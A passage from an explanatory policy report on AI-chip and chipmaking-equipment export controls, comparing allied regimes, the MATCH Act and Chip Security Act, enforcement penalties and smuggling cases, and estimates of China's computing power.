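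Suppose a French reseller wants to ship GPU servers to Central Asia that are on Finland's control list but not on France's. The Finnish listing does not automatically bind the reseller. It needs a French authorisation only if the French authority informs it that the servers may be for a use that threatens public security.

This arrangement lets a member state act quickly without waiting for the other twenty-six. It gives them a ready legal basis for following but does not oblige them to. A buyer refused in Finland can therefore try France or Italy, which is presumably why Dombrovskis wanted something closer to "one set of uniform EU controls".

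### The Dutch rules for ASML

The Netherlands wrote its national list mainly because of ASML. The company has never shipped an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government has not granted the required export licence. Until 2023, ASML could freely sell Chinese factories its older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

A DUV machine cannot print the finest features of an advanced chip in one exposure, but a factory can expose the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, a technique called multi-patterning. Each exposure must line up with the last, so the machine's alignment error largely determines how fine the chip's features can be. The Dutch government therefore based its control on that error.

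From 1 September 2023, ASML needed a licence to export immersion DUV machines with an alignment error of 1.5 nanometres or less. A year later the Dutch government raised the limit to 2.4 nanometres, which extended the requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, that the United States had already restricted for some Chinese factories. In April 2025 it added certain measuring and inspection equipment. The requirement applies to every destination outside the EU and does not mention China. Officials decide case by case, and they normally grant a licence for a machine going to a South Korean factory.

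In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI. Darroch (2026) reports in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* that the Dutch government hoped this would persuade Congress that ASML needed no further restrictions. The bill described below shows that Congress was not persuaded.

### Britain's end-use controls

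Britain kept the EU's export control system in its own law when it left the EU, and has since changed it separately. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) sets out the lists in force on 16 December 2025, which still applied at the start of 2026. Britain puts its national additions in Schedule 3 of the Export Control Order 2008. In April 2024 the government added quantum computers and certain semiconductor technologies, which were among the items that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could not agree to control.

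The British military end-use control applies more clearly to China than the EU's does. In May 2022 the government added China to the countries the control covers, and widened it from goods used to make weapons to any goods intended for armed forces, police, security services or their suppliers. The wider part applies only if the government informs the exporter. A London company selling unlisted AI software to a Chinese police supplier may therefore ship until it receives a notice, while an American company in its position would have to judge for itself whether the sale is allowed.

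### Japan's list of 23 machines

Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In July 2023 it added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. Like the Dutch rule, the list names no target country. But Japan made exports simpler for 42 trusted countries and regions, not including China, so a Japanese supplier needs an individual licence for each Chinese customer.

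Japan also revised its catch-all control for conventional weapons, effective October 2025. Previously, an exporter to most countries needed a licence under this control only if the trade ministry notified it. Now the exporter must also apply for a licence if it learns that the buyer will use certain higher-risk goods to develop or make such weapons. For these goods, this brings Japan closer to the American rule, in which an exporter's knowledge can trigger the licence requirement. The ministry can also notify exporters that they need a licence for shipments to trusted countries if it suspects that the goods will be sent on to another country.

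In November 2025 the Japanese cabinet approved another revision, which changed the list of goods, removed overlaps with other laws and added cases that need no licence (University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025)). The US bill aimed at ASML has created more uncertainty for Japanese toolmakers in 2026 than this revision, since it could also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

### South Korea's two systems

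South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a licence for "strategic items", most of which come from the international lists. Under the Act's catch-all, an exporter needs a "situational licence" for an unlisted product if it knows or suspects that the buyer will use the product for weapons, or if the government tells it to apply. Seoul has turned this catch-all into something close to a second item list for Russia and Belarus, but not for China. That list had grown to 1,402 products by September 2024.

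A separate Korean law protects "national core technology", which includes certain memory-chip designs and manufacturing processes. A company needs approval to transfer such technology abroad if it was developed with government money, and must otherwise report the transfer. The law is mainly meant to keep Korean companies ahead of their competitors, and it covers know-how rather than finished chips. For the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix and Samsung sell, the American restriction still matters most.

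Both companies also run large memory factories in China. They had standing US permission to send American equipment there until BIS withdrew it at the end of 2025. Reuters reported that Washington replaced it with annual licences for 2026. The factories have kept running, but the companies must now reapply each year, which gives South Korea a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with either the United States or China.

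### Taiwan lists Huawei and SMIC

On 10 June 2025 Taiwan added 601 parties, including Huawei and SMIC, to its entity list for "strategic high-tech commodities" under its Foreign Trade Act. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to ship such goods to anyone on the list.

The listing changed little for TSMC, which had already stopped supplying Huawei under pressure from US law. It matters more to smaller companies. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Taiwanese suppliers were helping to build chip factories linked to Huawei, and some of that work used no American technology that BIS could easily control. The listing was also a political step that Taiwan had previously avoided, since it placed Chinese technology companies alongside parties from Iran, Pakistan and Russia.

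Taiwan's list does not replace the American checks, because it works only if the buyer uses its real name. The foundry rules that BIS tightened in November 2026 apply even to a chip designer that Taiwanese authorities don't know about.

Taiwan and Malaysia model their lists of controlled goods on the EU's. A change to the EU list can therefore spread beyond Europe, though each government has to adopt it.

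### Malaysia's catch-all for American chips

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The requirement also covers chips that only pass through the country. The chips were not on Malaysia's control list, so the ministry relied on section 12, the Act's catch-all clause. Under that section, a company that knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that an unlisted item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it. The ministry said the measure closed a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

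The rule is unusual because it depends on where a chip's technology comes from. It covers an Nvidia chip but not a Huawei chip of the same speed, which makes sense only if the rule is meant to satisfy the US government.

In the invented sale to a Malaysian data centre, the Malaysian rule would apply if the operator later tried to send the servers from Johor to Shenzhen. It has no effect while they stay in Johor, because it does not cover importing the chips or renting them to a Chinese company. In November 2026 the US government imposed its own licence requirement on shipments to Malaysia, which suggests it did not think the Malaysian permit was enough.

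### The systems side by side

| Jurisdiction | Item list | Entity list | Catch-all trigger | Reach over foreign-made goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips, their memory and chipmaking equipment | Yes, often for everything subject to the EAR | Seller's knowledge, or a notice from BIS | Wide, through US content and US technology |
| EU | Chipmaking equipment, quantum computers and some chips | None in the dual-use regulation, though sanctions laws name companies | Notice from the authority; aware exporters must report | None comparable |
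| Netherlands | EU list plus national equipment list | As for the EU | As for the EU | None comparable |
| United Kingdom | List inherited from the EU plus national entries | No general list | Notice, or in some cases knowledge or suspicion | None comparable |
| Japan | International lists plus 23 types of chipmaking equipment | End-user list, mainly a warning about weapons programmes | Notice, or knowledge of a weapons use | None comparable |
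| South Korea | Mostly international lists | List of traders of concern | Notice, knowledge or suspicion | None comparable |
| Taiwan | Modelled on the EU list | Yes, including Huawei and SMIC | Suspected weapons use | None comparable |
| Malaysia | Modelled on the EU list | Short lists, largely based on UN sanctions | Knowledge or reasonable suspicion | None, but covers foreign goods in transit |

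Allies can attach conditions to a licence, and many also control brokers and transit. The largest difference, shown in the last column, is that no ally claims authority over a foreign factory's output on the grounds that the factory used the ally's machines. The Netherlands could try to do so with a foreign direct product rule. Because almost every advanced chip in the world is made with an ASML machine, the rule would cover most of the industry, including chips made in the United States.

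### Why allies differ

Some of the difference is legal. BIS can restrict a product for broad foreign policy reasons, but a Dutch official using Article 9 must cite public security or human rights. A rule that openly aimed to slow China's economy would be hard to defend on either ground. This helps explain why the Dutch and Japanese rules describe machines and don't mention China, even though everyone involved knew the rules were aimed at Chinese customers.

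Commercial exposure probably matters more. Chinese customers accounted for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk from the American bill at up to $9 billion. Darroch reports that the bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, which would be a serious but not ruinous loss for the Netherlands' largest company.

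According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, allies also face a coordination problem because restrictions work only if suppliers move together, and no country wants to leave the Chinese market first. If Japan stops selling etching machines and South Korea does not, Japan loses the business and China still gets its machines. American companies make the same complaint about US allies. Senators who support the MATCH Act argue in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that US controls on equipment are stronger than close partners' and put American companies last.

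Governments also disagree about the danger. Taiwan faces a direct military threat from China and has a clear interest in weakening China's chip industry. Malaysia faces no such threat and sees AI mostly as a source of investment. The Netherlands, in between, has accepted that advanced lithography could help the Chinese military, but it does not accept that every older machine does or that the United States should decide which ones do.

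### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon give allies a deadline to adopt American-style controls on chipmaking equipment, through the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Members of the House of Representatives introduced the bill on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April (AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026)). The original version would have banned DUV machines for all of China, named five Chinese companies in the statute and set the allies' deadline at 150 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

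The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version from June, is more patient. It would work as follows.

1. Within 90 days of enactment, officials identify the "key chokepoint" machines and components that China cannot make in comparable quality and volume, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
2. Meanwhile, they ask allied governments to refuse most exports of those machines to China and to require licences for servicing equipment in the listed factories.
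3. After 240 days, they either certify to Congress that every supplier country has done this or name those that have not. The Commerce Secretary can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. For the countries named, the Secretary must apply US controls to their machines, directly or by restricting the American parts inside them.
5. If an ally later adopts matching controls, officials can lift the American ones, and must restore them if the ally weakens its own.

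The threat in step 4 is credible because ASML makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego and the bill names such light sources. Washington would therefore not have to rely on a remote US link such as a microcontroller. The bill also lowers the minimum share of US content to zero. Its countrywide ban on new machines would exempt existing factories in China owned by companies based outside China, such as Samsung.

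FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group campaigning for the bill, says that gaps in Dutch and Japanese controls let China import hundreds of older DUV machines, and that ending their servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. The first claim is consistent with what the Dutch rules allowed before 2024. The second is a forecast that depends on how quickly Chinese engineers learn to maintain the machines themselves. Still, the bill would probably add most by restricting servicing, because a ban on sales doesn't affect machines that China already has.

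The Dutch objection is mainly about who decides. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the government had called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with its own reasons to publicise the dispute. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on controls by consultation. Beijing has also denounced the bill, as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

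The Dutch objection to the deadline is reasonable. Their government tightened its rules in 2023, 2024 and 2025 after talks with Washington, and a law that demands cooperation by a deadline may make it harder to get agreement to the next request. But talks alone have not solved the coordination problem, and servicing and many older machines remain largely outside a common policy. A deadline that applies to every supplier at once at least removes the fear of moving first.

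ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* warns that putting equipment controls into a statute would make them almost impossible to change. The bill's June version is less rigid, since it expires after five years and lets officials revise the list of machines annually. But it would still prevent a president from trading these controls for something such as rare earths.

By early December the bill was attached to the annual defence bill. On 8 December IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought it too broad, that it might slip to 2027, and that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to lobby against it. A day later, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House's final text included it, along with the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales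 of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress was expected to vote within days. If the final law keeps the June timetable and takes effect at the end of December, allies will have until late August 2027 to match the American controls, or late October with the extension.

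## How well are the controls enforced, and do they work?

Since 2025, American officials have imposed some of their largest export penalties. Smugglers have probably still moved the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s into China. Even so, Chinese developers have far less computing power than their American rivals. It is harder to tell how much of that gap comes from the controls and how long it will last.

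### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

BIS can fine a company that broke the rules by mistake. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is higher, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Deliberate violations are crimes that carry up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from dealing in any American exports, which could ruin a server maker faster than a fine would.

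David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, considers the fines too low to deter violations. His office had a budget of $87 million in fiscal year 2025, and its cases brought in $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures. That total is well above the budget, but a few big settlements probably make up most of it, so it is little help in estimating how many violations BIS misses.

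Companies that report their own violations usually pay smaller penalties. In an egregious case, BIS's guidelines cap the starting penalty at half the statutory maximum if the company came forward. For $10 million of illegal sales, that lowers the starting penalty from as much as $20 million to at most $10 million. This appeals to a large manufacturer whose auditors may find the violation anyway, but a shell company set up for smuggling has nothing to gain from it. Staff also have to recognise a violation before they can disclose it, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach have slowed.

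### Staff and inspections

In an end-use check, an official visits a buyer before BIS decides on a licence, or after delivery, to see whether the business is genuine and the goods are where they should be. BIS (2025) calls these checks a critical element of its work, but it has few officers abroad to carry them out. It had 12 in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). BIS has since raised the number to 25 and wants more than 65 (Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*).

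BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needs. For 2027, BIS has asked for $450 million, up from $235 million. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* puts the request at 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes all 1,077 as new, but the new posts it lists add up to 425, so 1,077 is more likely the total.

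Torres Trade Law reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress investigators have more leads than they can handle. More agents would help with that, but they would help less with rented computing power, because an inspector can count the servers in a building but can't easily see who is using them.

### Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials

In April 2023, the American hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, BIS's largest penalty, for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives. The drives were made abroad but came under US law through the foreign direct product rule.

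In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. From 2015 to 2021 it had sold chip-design tools through a front customer to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. Some of Cadence's employees in China knew who the real customer was. BIS later named the front customer in a letter to the company.

In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending ion implanters to a Chinese company on the Entity List without a licence. It had shipped them to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) names the buyer as SMIC and counts 56 shipments. BIS (2026) values the machines at $126 million, so the fine was the maximum allowed, twice the transaction value. Seagate's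 fine was larger, but was about 27 percent of the value of the sales involved.

That difference gives some support to Kessler (2026), who called earlier penalties "anemic" in *FY27 BIS Budget*. But punishment was slow in all three cases. Applied Materials shipped its machines in 2021 and 2022, so SMIC could have used them for about four years before the settlement.

All three cases also involved enforcement of the Entity List. A listing helps investigators because they can show that a listed company received the goods, without having to prove how it used them.

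### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

The most damaging known evasion may be the Sophgo case, in which TSMC dies reached Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies this way. A teardown cited by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025.

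Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but BIS does not appear to have announced one. A fine would not recover the dies. The failure concerns the foreign direct product rule and the foundry checks, because the law already covered these chips and the difficulty was finding out who had ordered them.

### Smuggling prosecutions

The first big smuggling cases involved small intermediaries. In August 2025 prosecutors announced charges against two people in California linked to the company ALX Solutions. In October Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that they exported or tried to export. In November prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through a firm called Janford Realtor, which sold no property despite its name.

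In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, but not the company itself. The three allegedly arranged $2.5 billion of server sales to a company that passed many of the machines on to China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the servers contained roughly 80,000 chips, with about 40 times the computing power involved in the three 2025 cases combined. Prosecutors traced $510 million of servers to China, but their other allegations are less precise.

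These schemes generally relied on intermediaries in third countries and false statements about the goods or their final user. In June 2026, for example, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers that the shipper had declared as computer components (OECD, *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport*, 2026).

Smaller purchases also continue. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that universities already on a US blacklist also obtained chips. The Entity List was meant to stop such buyers. A few dozen chips can't train a frontier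 model, but they may be enough for military research.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS listed in November 2026, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspections found servers with the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. These figures come from Bloomberg, and Epoch AI uses them to estimate that about 50,000 chips are unaccounted for. Some of these could have been in storage or at other sites, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none were diverted.

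The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Officials visited the company with Singaporean police in June 2025 (CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026)). Nvidia stopped selling to it that same month (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026)).

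Bloomberg then found that Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Both claims could be true, because Megaspeed reportedly also bought servers from another manufacturer. A chip designer's no-sell list is of limited use if its customers can still supply the same buyer.

Some former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling (CBS News, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, 2026). BIS's long delay in listing Megaspeed lends the allegation some support, though investigators sometimes hold back public action to avoid alerting a suspect. On 30 November Nvidia announced larger export-control and national-security programmes (Dille, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security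 programs*, 2026).

### Can a chip report where it is?

Location verification would let BIS or an exporter check on a chip without visiting it. In the most discussed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore and a chip sold to Johor replies in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is less informative because the network may be busy. The chip also needs a secret key so that another computer can't answer for it.

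The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism, but not necessarily one based on location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a mechanism that can reliably reveal diversion, and could choose periodic audits or inventories. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Random visits would address that, and the quoted text does not rule them out.

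The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

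The Act is in the same pending defence bill as the MATCH Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the package of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Location checks would mainly strengthen item-based controls. They could show that an H200 had moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but not that a Chinese company was renting one in Johor.

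### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Researchers often count different chips in "H100 equivalents", usually by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by an H100's. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power.

Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips were diverted to China in two ways. It first added up the alleged diversions, about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases to get 530,000. It then multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's grey market by the likely sales of each to get 700,000. Its final figure combines the two estimates.

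The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 percent. If the known allegations are all true, the total is about 350,000 at 80 percent detection and 2.8 million at 10 percent. One new case can also change an estimate substantially. A ChinaTalk analyst raised his median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

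| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | about 17,000 to 780,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates confirm each other less than they appear to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS (2025) estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of the same model.

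Trade records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Some of the gap may be innocent, because countries often record imports by where goods were made and exports by where they are going next.

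Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that much if they could easily get enough chips legally, so the controls appear to make computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, even though many chips get through.

### How much computing power does China have?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's compute from every source it could identify and reaches 2.8 million H100 equivalents, compared with about 20 million worldwide. A second ChinaTalk article estimates the total from what Chinese developers need to train and run their models, and reaches nearly the same figure.

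| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Restriction it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Chip thresholds and licence policy |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Enforcement of the chip and headquarters rules |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Foundry, memory and equipment controls |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Catch-all controls on end use |

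Renting is the largest and least certain source, and BIS barely restricted it until November 2026. Without it, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world's supply. This fits Epoch AI's separate estimate, based on customs records and production data, that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States.

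Chinese chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extreme of the ranges. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the figure at 4 percent for 2026, using production assumptions it describes as very generous to Huawei.

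Epoch AI based its estimate on the memory available to Huawei. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects that supply to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips would use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had no other source of this memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

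Other reports also describe tight supply. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker was yet producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei admits it can't meet demand. These findings are the best evidence that item-based controls on memory and equipment work, especially as so many finished chips have got past the controls on them. But the comparison uses rated speeds. Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth, which matters for running models, and probably worse in practice on training, because its software is less mature.

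### Chip shortages and the performance gap

Chinese developers have often said they lack chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less computing power in training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at 20 percent or less. He said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power and left little for research.

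DeepSeek admitted a specific weakness in a technical report, and the admission had no obvious benefit for the company. Other statements of this kind can be excuses, or appeals for permission to buy American chips.

But the performance gap is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In December the best Chinese models were still only months behind the best public American ones, although American developers also had stronger unreleased models.

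Several things could explain this. Published research lets a follower avoid expensive mistakes, and Chinese engineers have become good at saving computation. Distillation may help too. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad throughout this period, so their models are not evidence of what they would achieve under strict controls.

A shortage may also limit how widely companies can offer their models more than it limits the quality of their best one. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower prices and weaker demand for paid software in China probably explain some of that gap, so it doesn't measure how much the controls have cost these firms.

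### What do the economic studies find?

In a 2024 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied what happened to American suppliers when the US government restricted exports to their Chinese customers. They compared these suppliers with similar companies that had no such customers. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what the market would predict, a total loss of about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers who were not restricted, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced lost Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

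This is good evidence about entity-based controls, because the restrictions hit some suppliers and not others. It is weaker evidence about Nvidia, whose annual revenue rose from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years to January 2025, despite the chip rules. When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell other customers many of the chips it would have sent to China. It can't do this with a chip designed only for China, such as the H20, on which it took a loss.

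The evidence on Chinese innovation is thinner. In a working paper based on Chinese and American patents, Han, Jiang and Mei found that Chinese companies in fields that were separating from American technology produced more patents but had lower productivity and market value. The study measured technological separation in general, so it can't isolate the effect of export controls. Its findings suggest that patent counts are a poor measure of whether substitution is succeeding.

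A closer parallel is China's own restrictions on rare earth exports after 2010. Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that innovation surged abroad in industries that depended on rare earths, which suggests that export controls can encourage the target to innovate. But companies could redesign many products to use less rare earth, while China has to reproduce some of the most complicated machines in the world.

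### Three views of the controls

Supporters argue that the controls give the United States time. They expect China to make good AI chips eventually, but think a lead of several years matters if AI is advancing quickly. The estimates of Huawei's output support the claim that China is short of chips, but they do not show that the United States is using the time well, or that a lead of a few months in models outweighs the drawbacks of the controls.

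Critics reply that the controls speed up Chinese substitution. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. Since then, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* has found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that the two companies are set to dominate sales of AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly the whole market.

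However, suppliers can hold a large share of a market that is short of chips without supplying many chips. The controls are also not the only cause of the shortage. In May 2026 the US government approved H200 sales to ten major Chinese firms, but the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them (Forkast). Beijing seems willing to accept a shortage to build up its own suppliers. The critics can fairly answer that American controls prompted it to do so, though China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022.

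Others think the controls work only if the government enforces them. The *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) from ARI, an advocacy group that wants a larger BIS budget, argues that the controls have already hampered China but that smuggling could undo the gains. This seems right about finished chips, since smugglers may have brought more of them into China than it bought legally. It is less true of chipmaking machines, which are larger and fewer and depend on the manufacturer's engineers.

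These views are partly compatible, because controls could keep China short of chips until 2030 and also leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. The following evidence would help distinguish between them.

| Evidence | How to read it | Restriction it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2028 | Near 1 percent of Nvidia's would favour "buying time"; well above 6 percent would favour "faster substitution" | Item-based, on memory and equipment |
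| Chinese purchases of licensed H200s | If Beijing keeps blocking them, looser US rules would do little to slow substitution | Licence policy for listed chips |
| Grey-market prices after a crackdown | A higher premium would suggest that enforcement reduces supply | Item-based and catch-all |
| The lag of Chinese models after February 2027, when the grace period for existing rentals ends | A longer lag would suggest that rented chips had mattered | Catch-all, on remote access |
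| Growth of listed companies against similar unlisted ones | No difference would suggest that listing adds little | Entity-based |
| Fundraising by Chinese AI firms after a US investment ban | No decline would suggest that other investors replace American ones | Financial and sectoral |

BIS could also measure the rate of diversion, at least among buyers with a real site to inspect, by auditing a random sample of data centres that had bought restricted chips and publishing the share of chips that were missing. Researchers now have to guess this rate from the cases that investigators happen to uncover.
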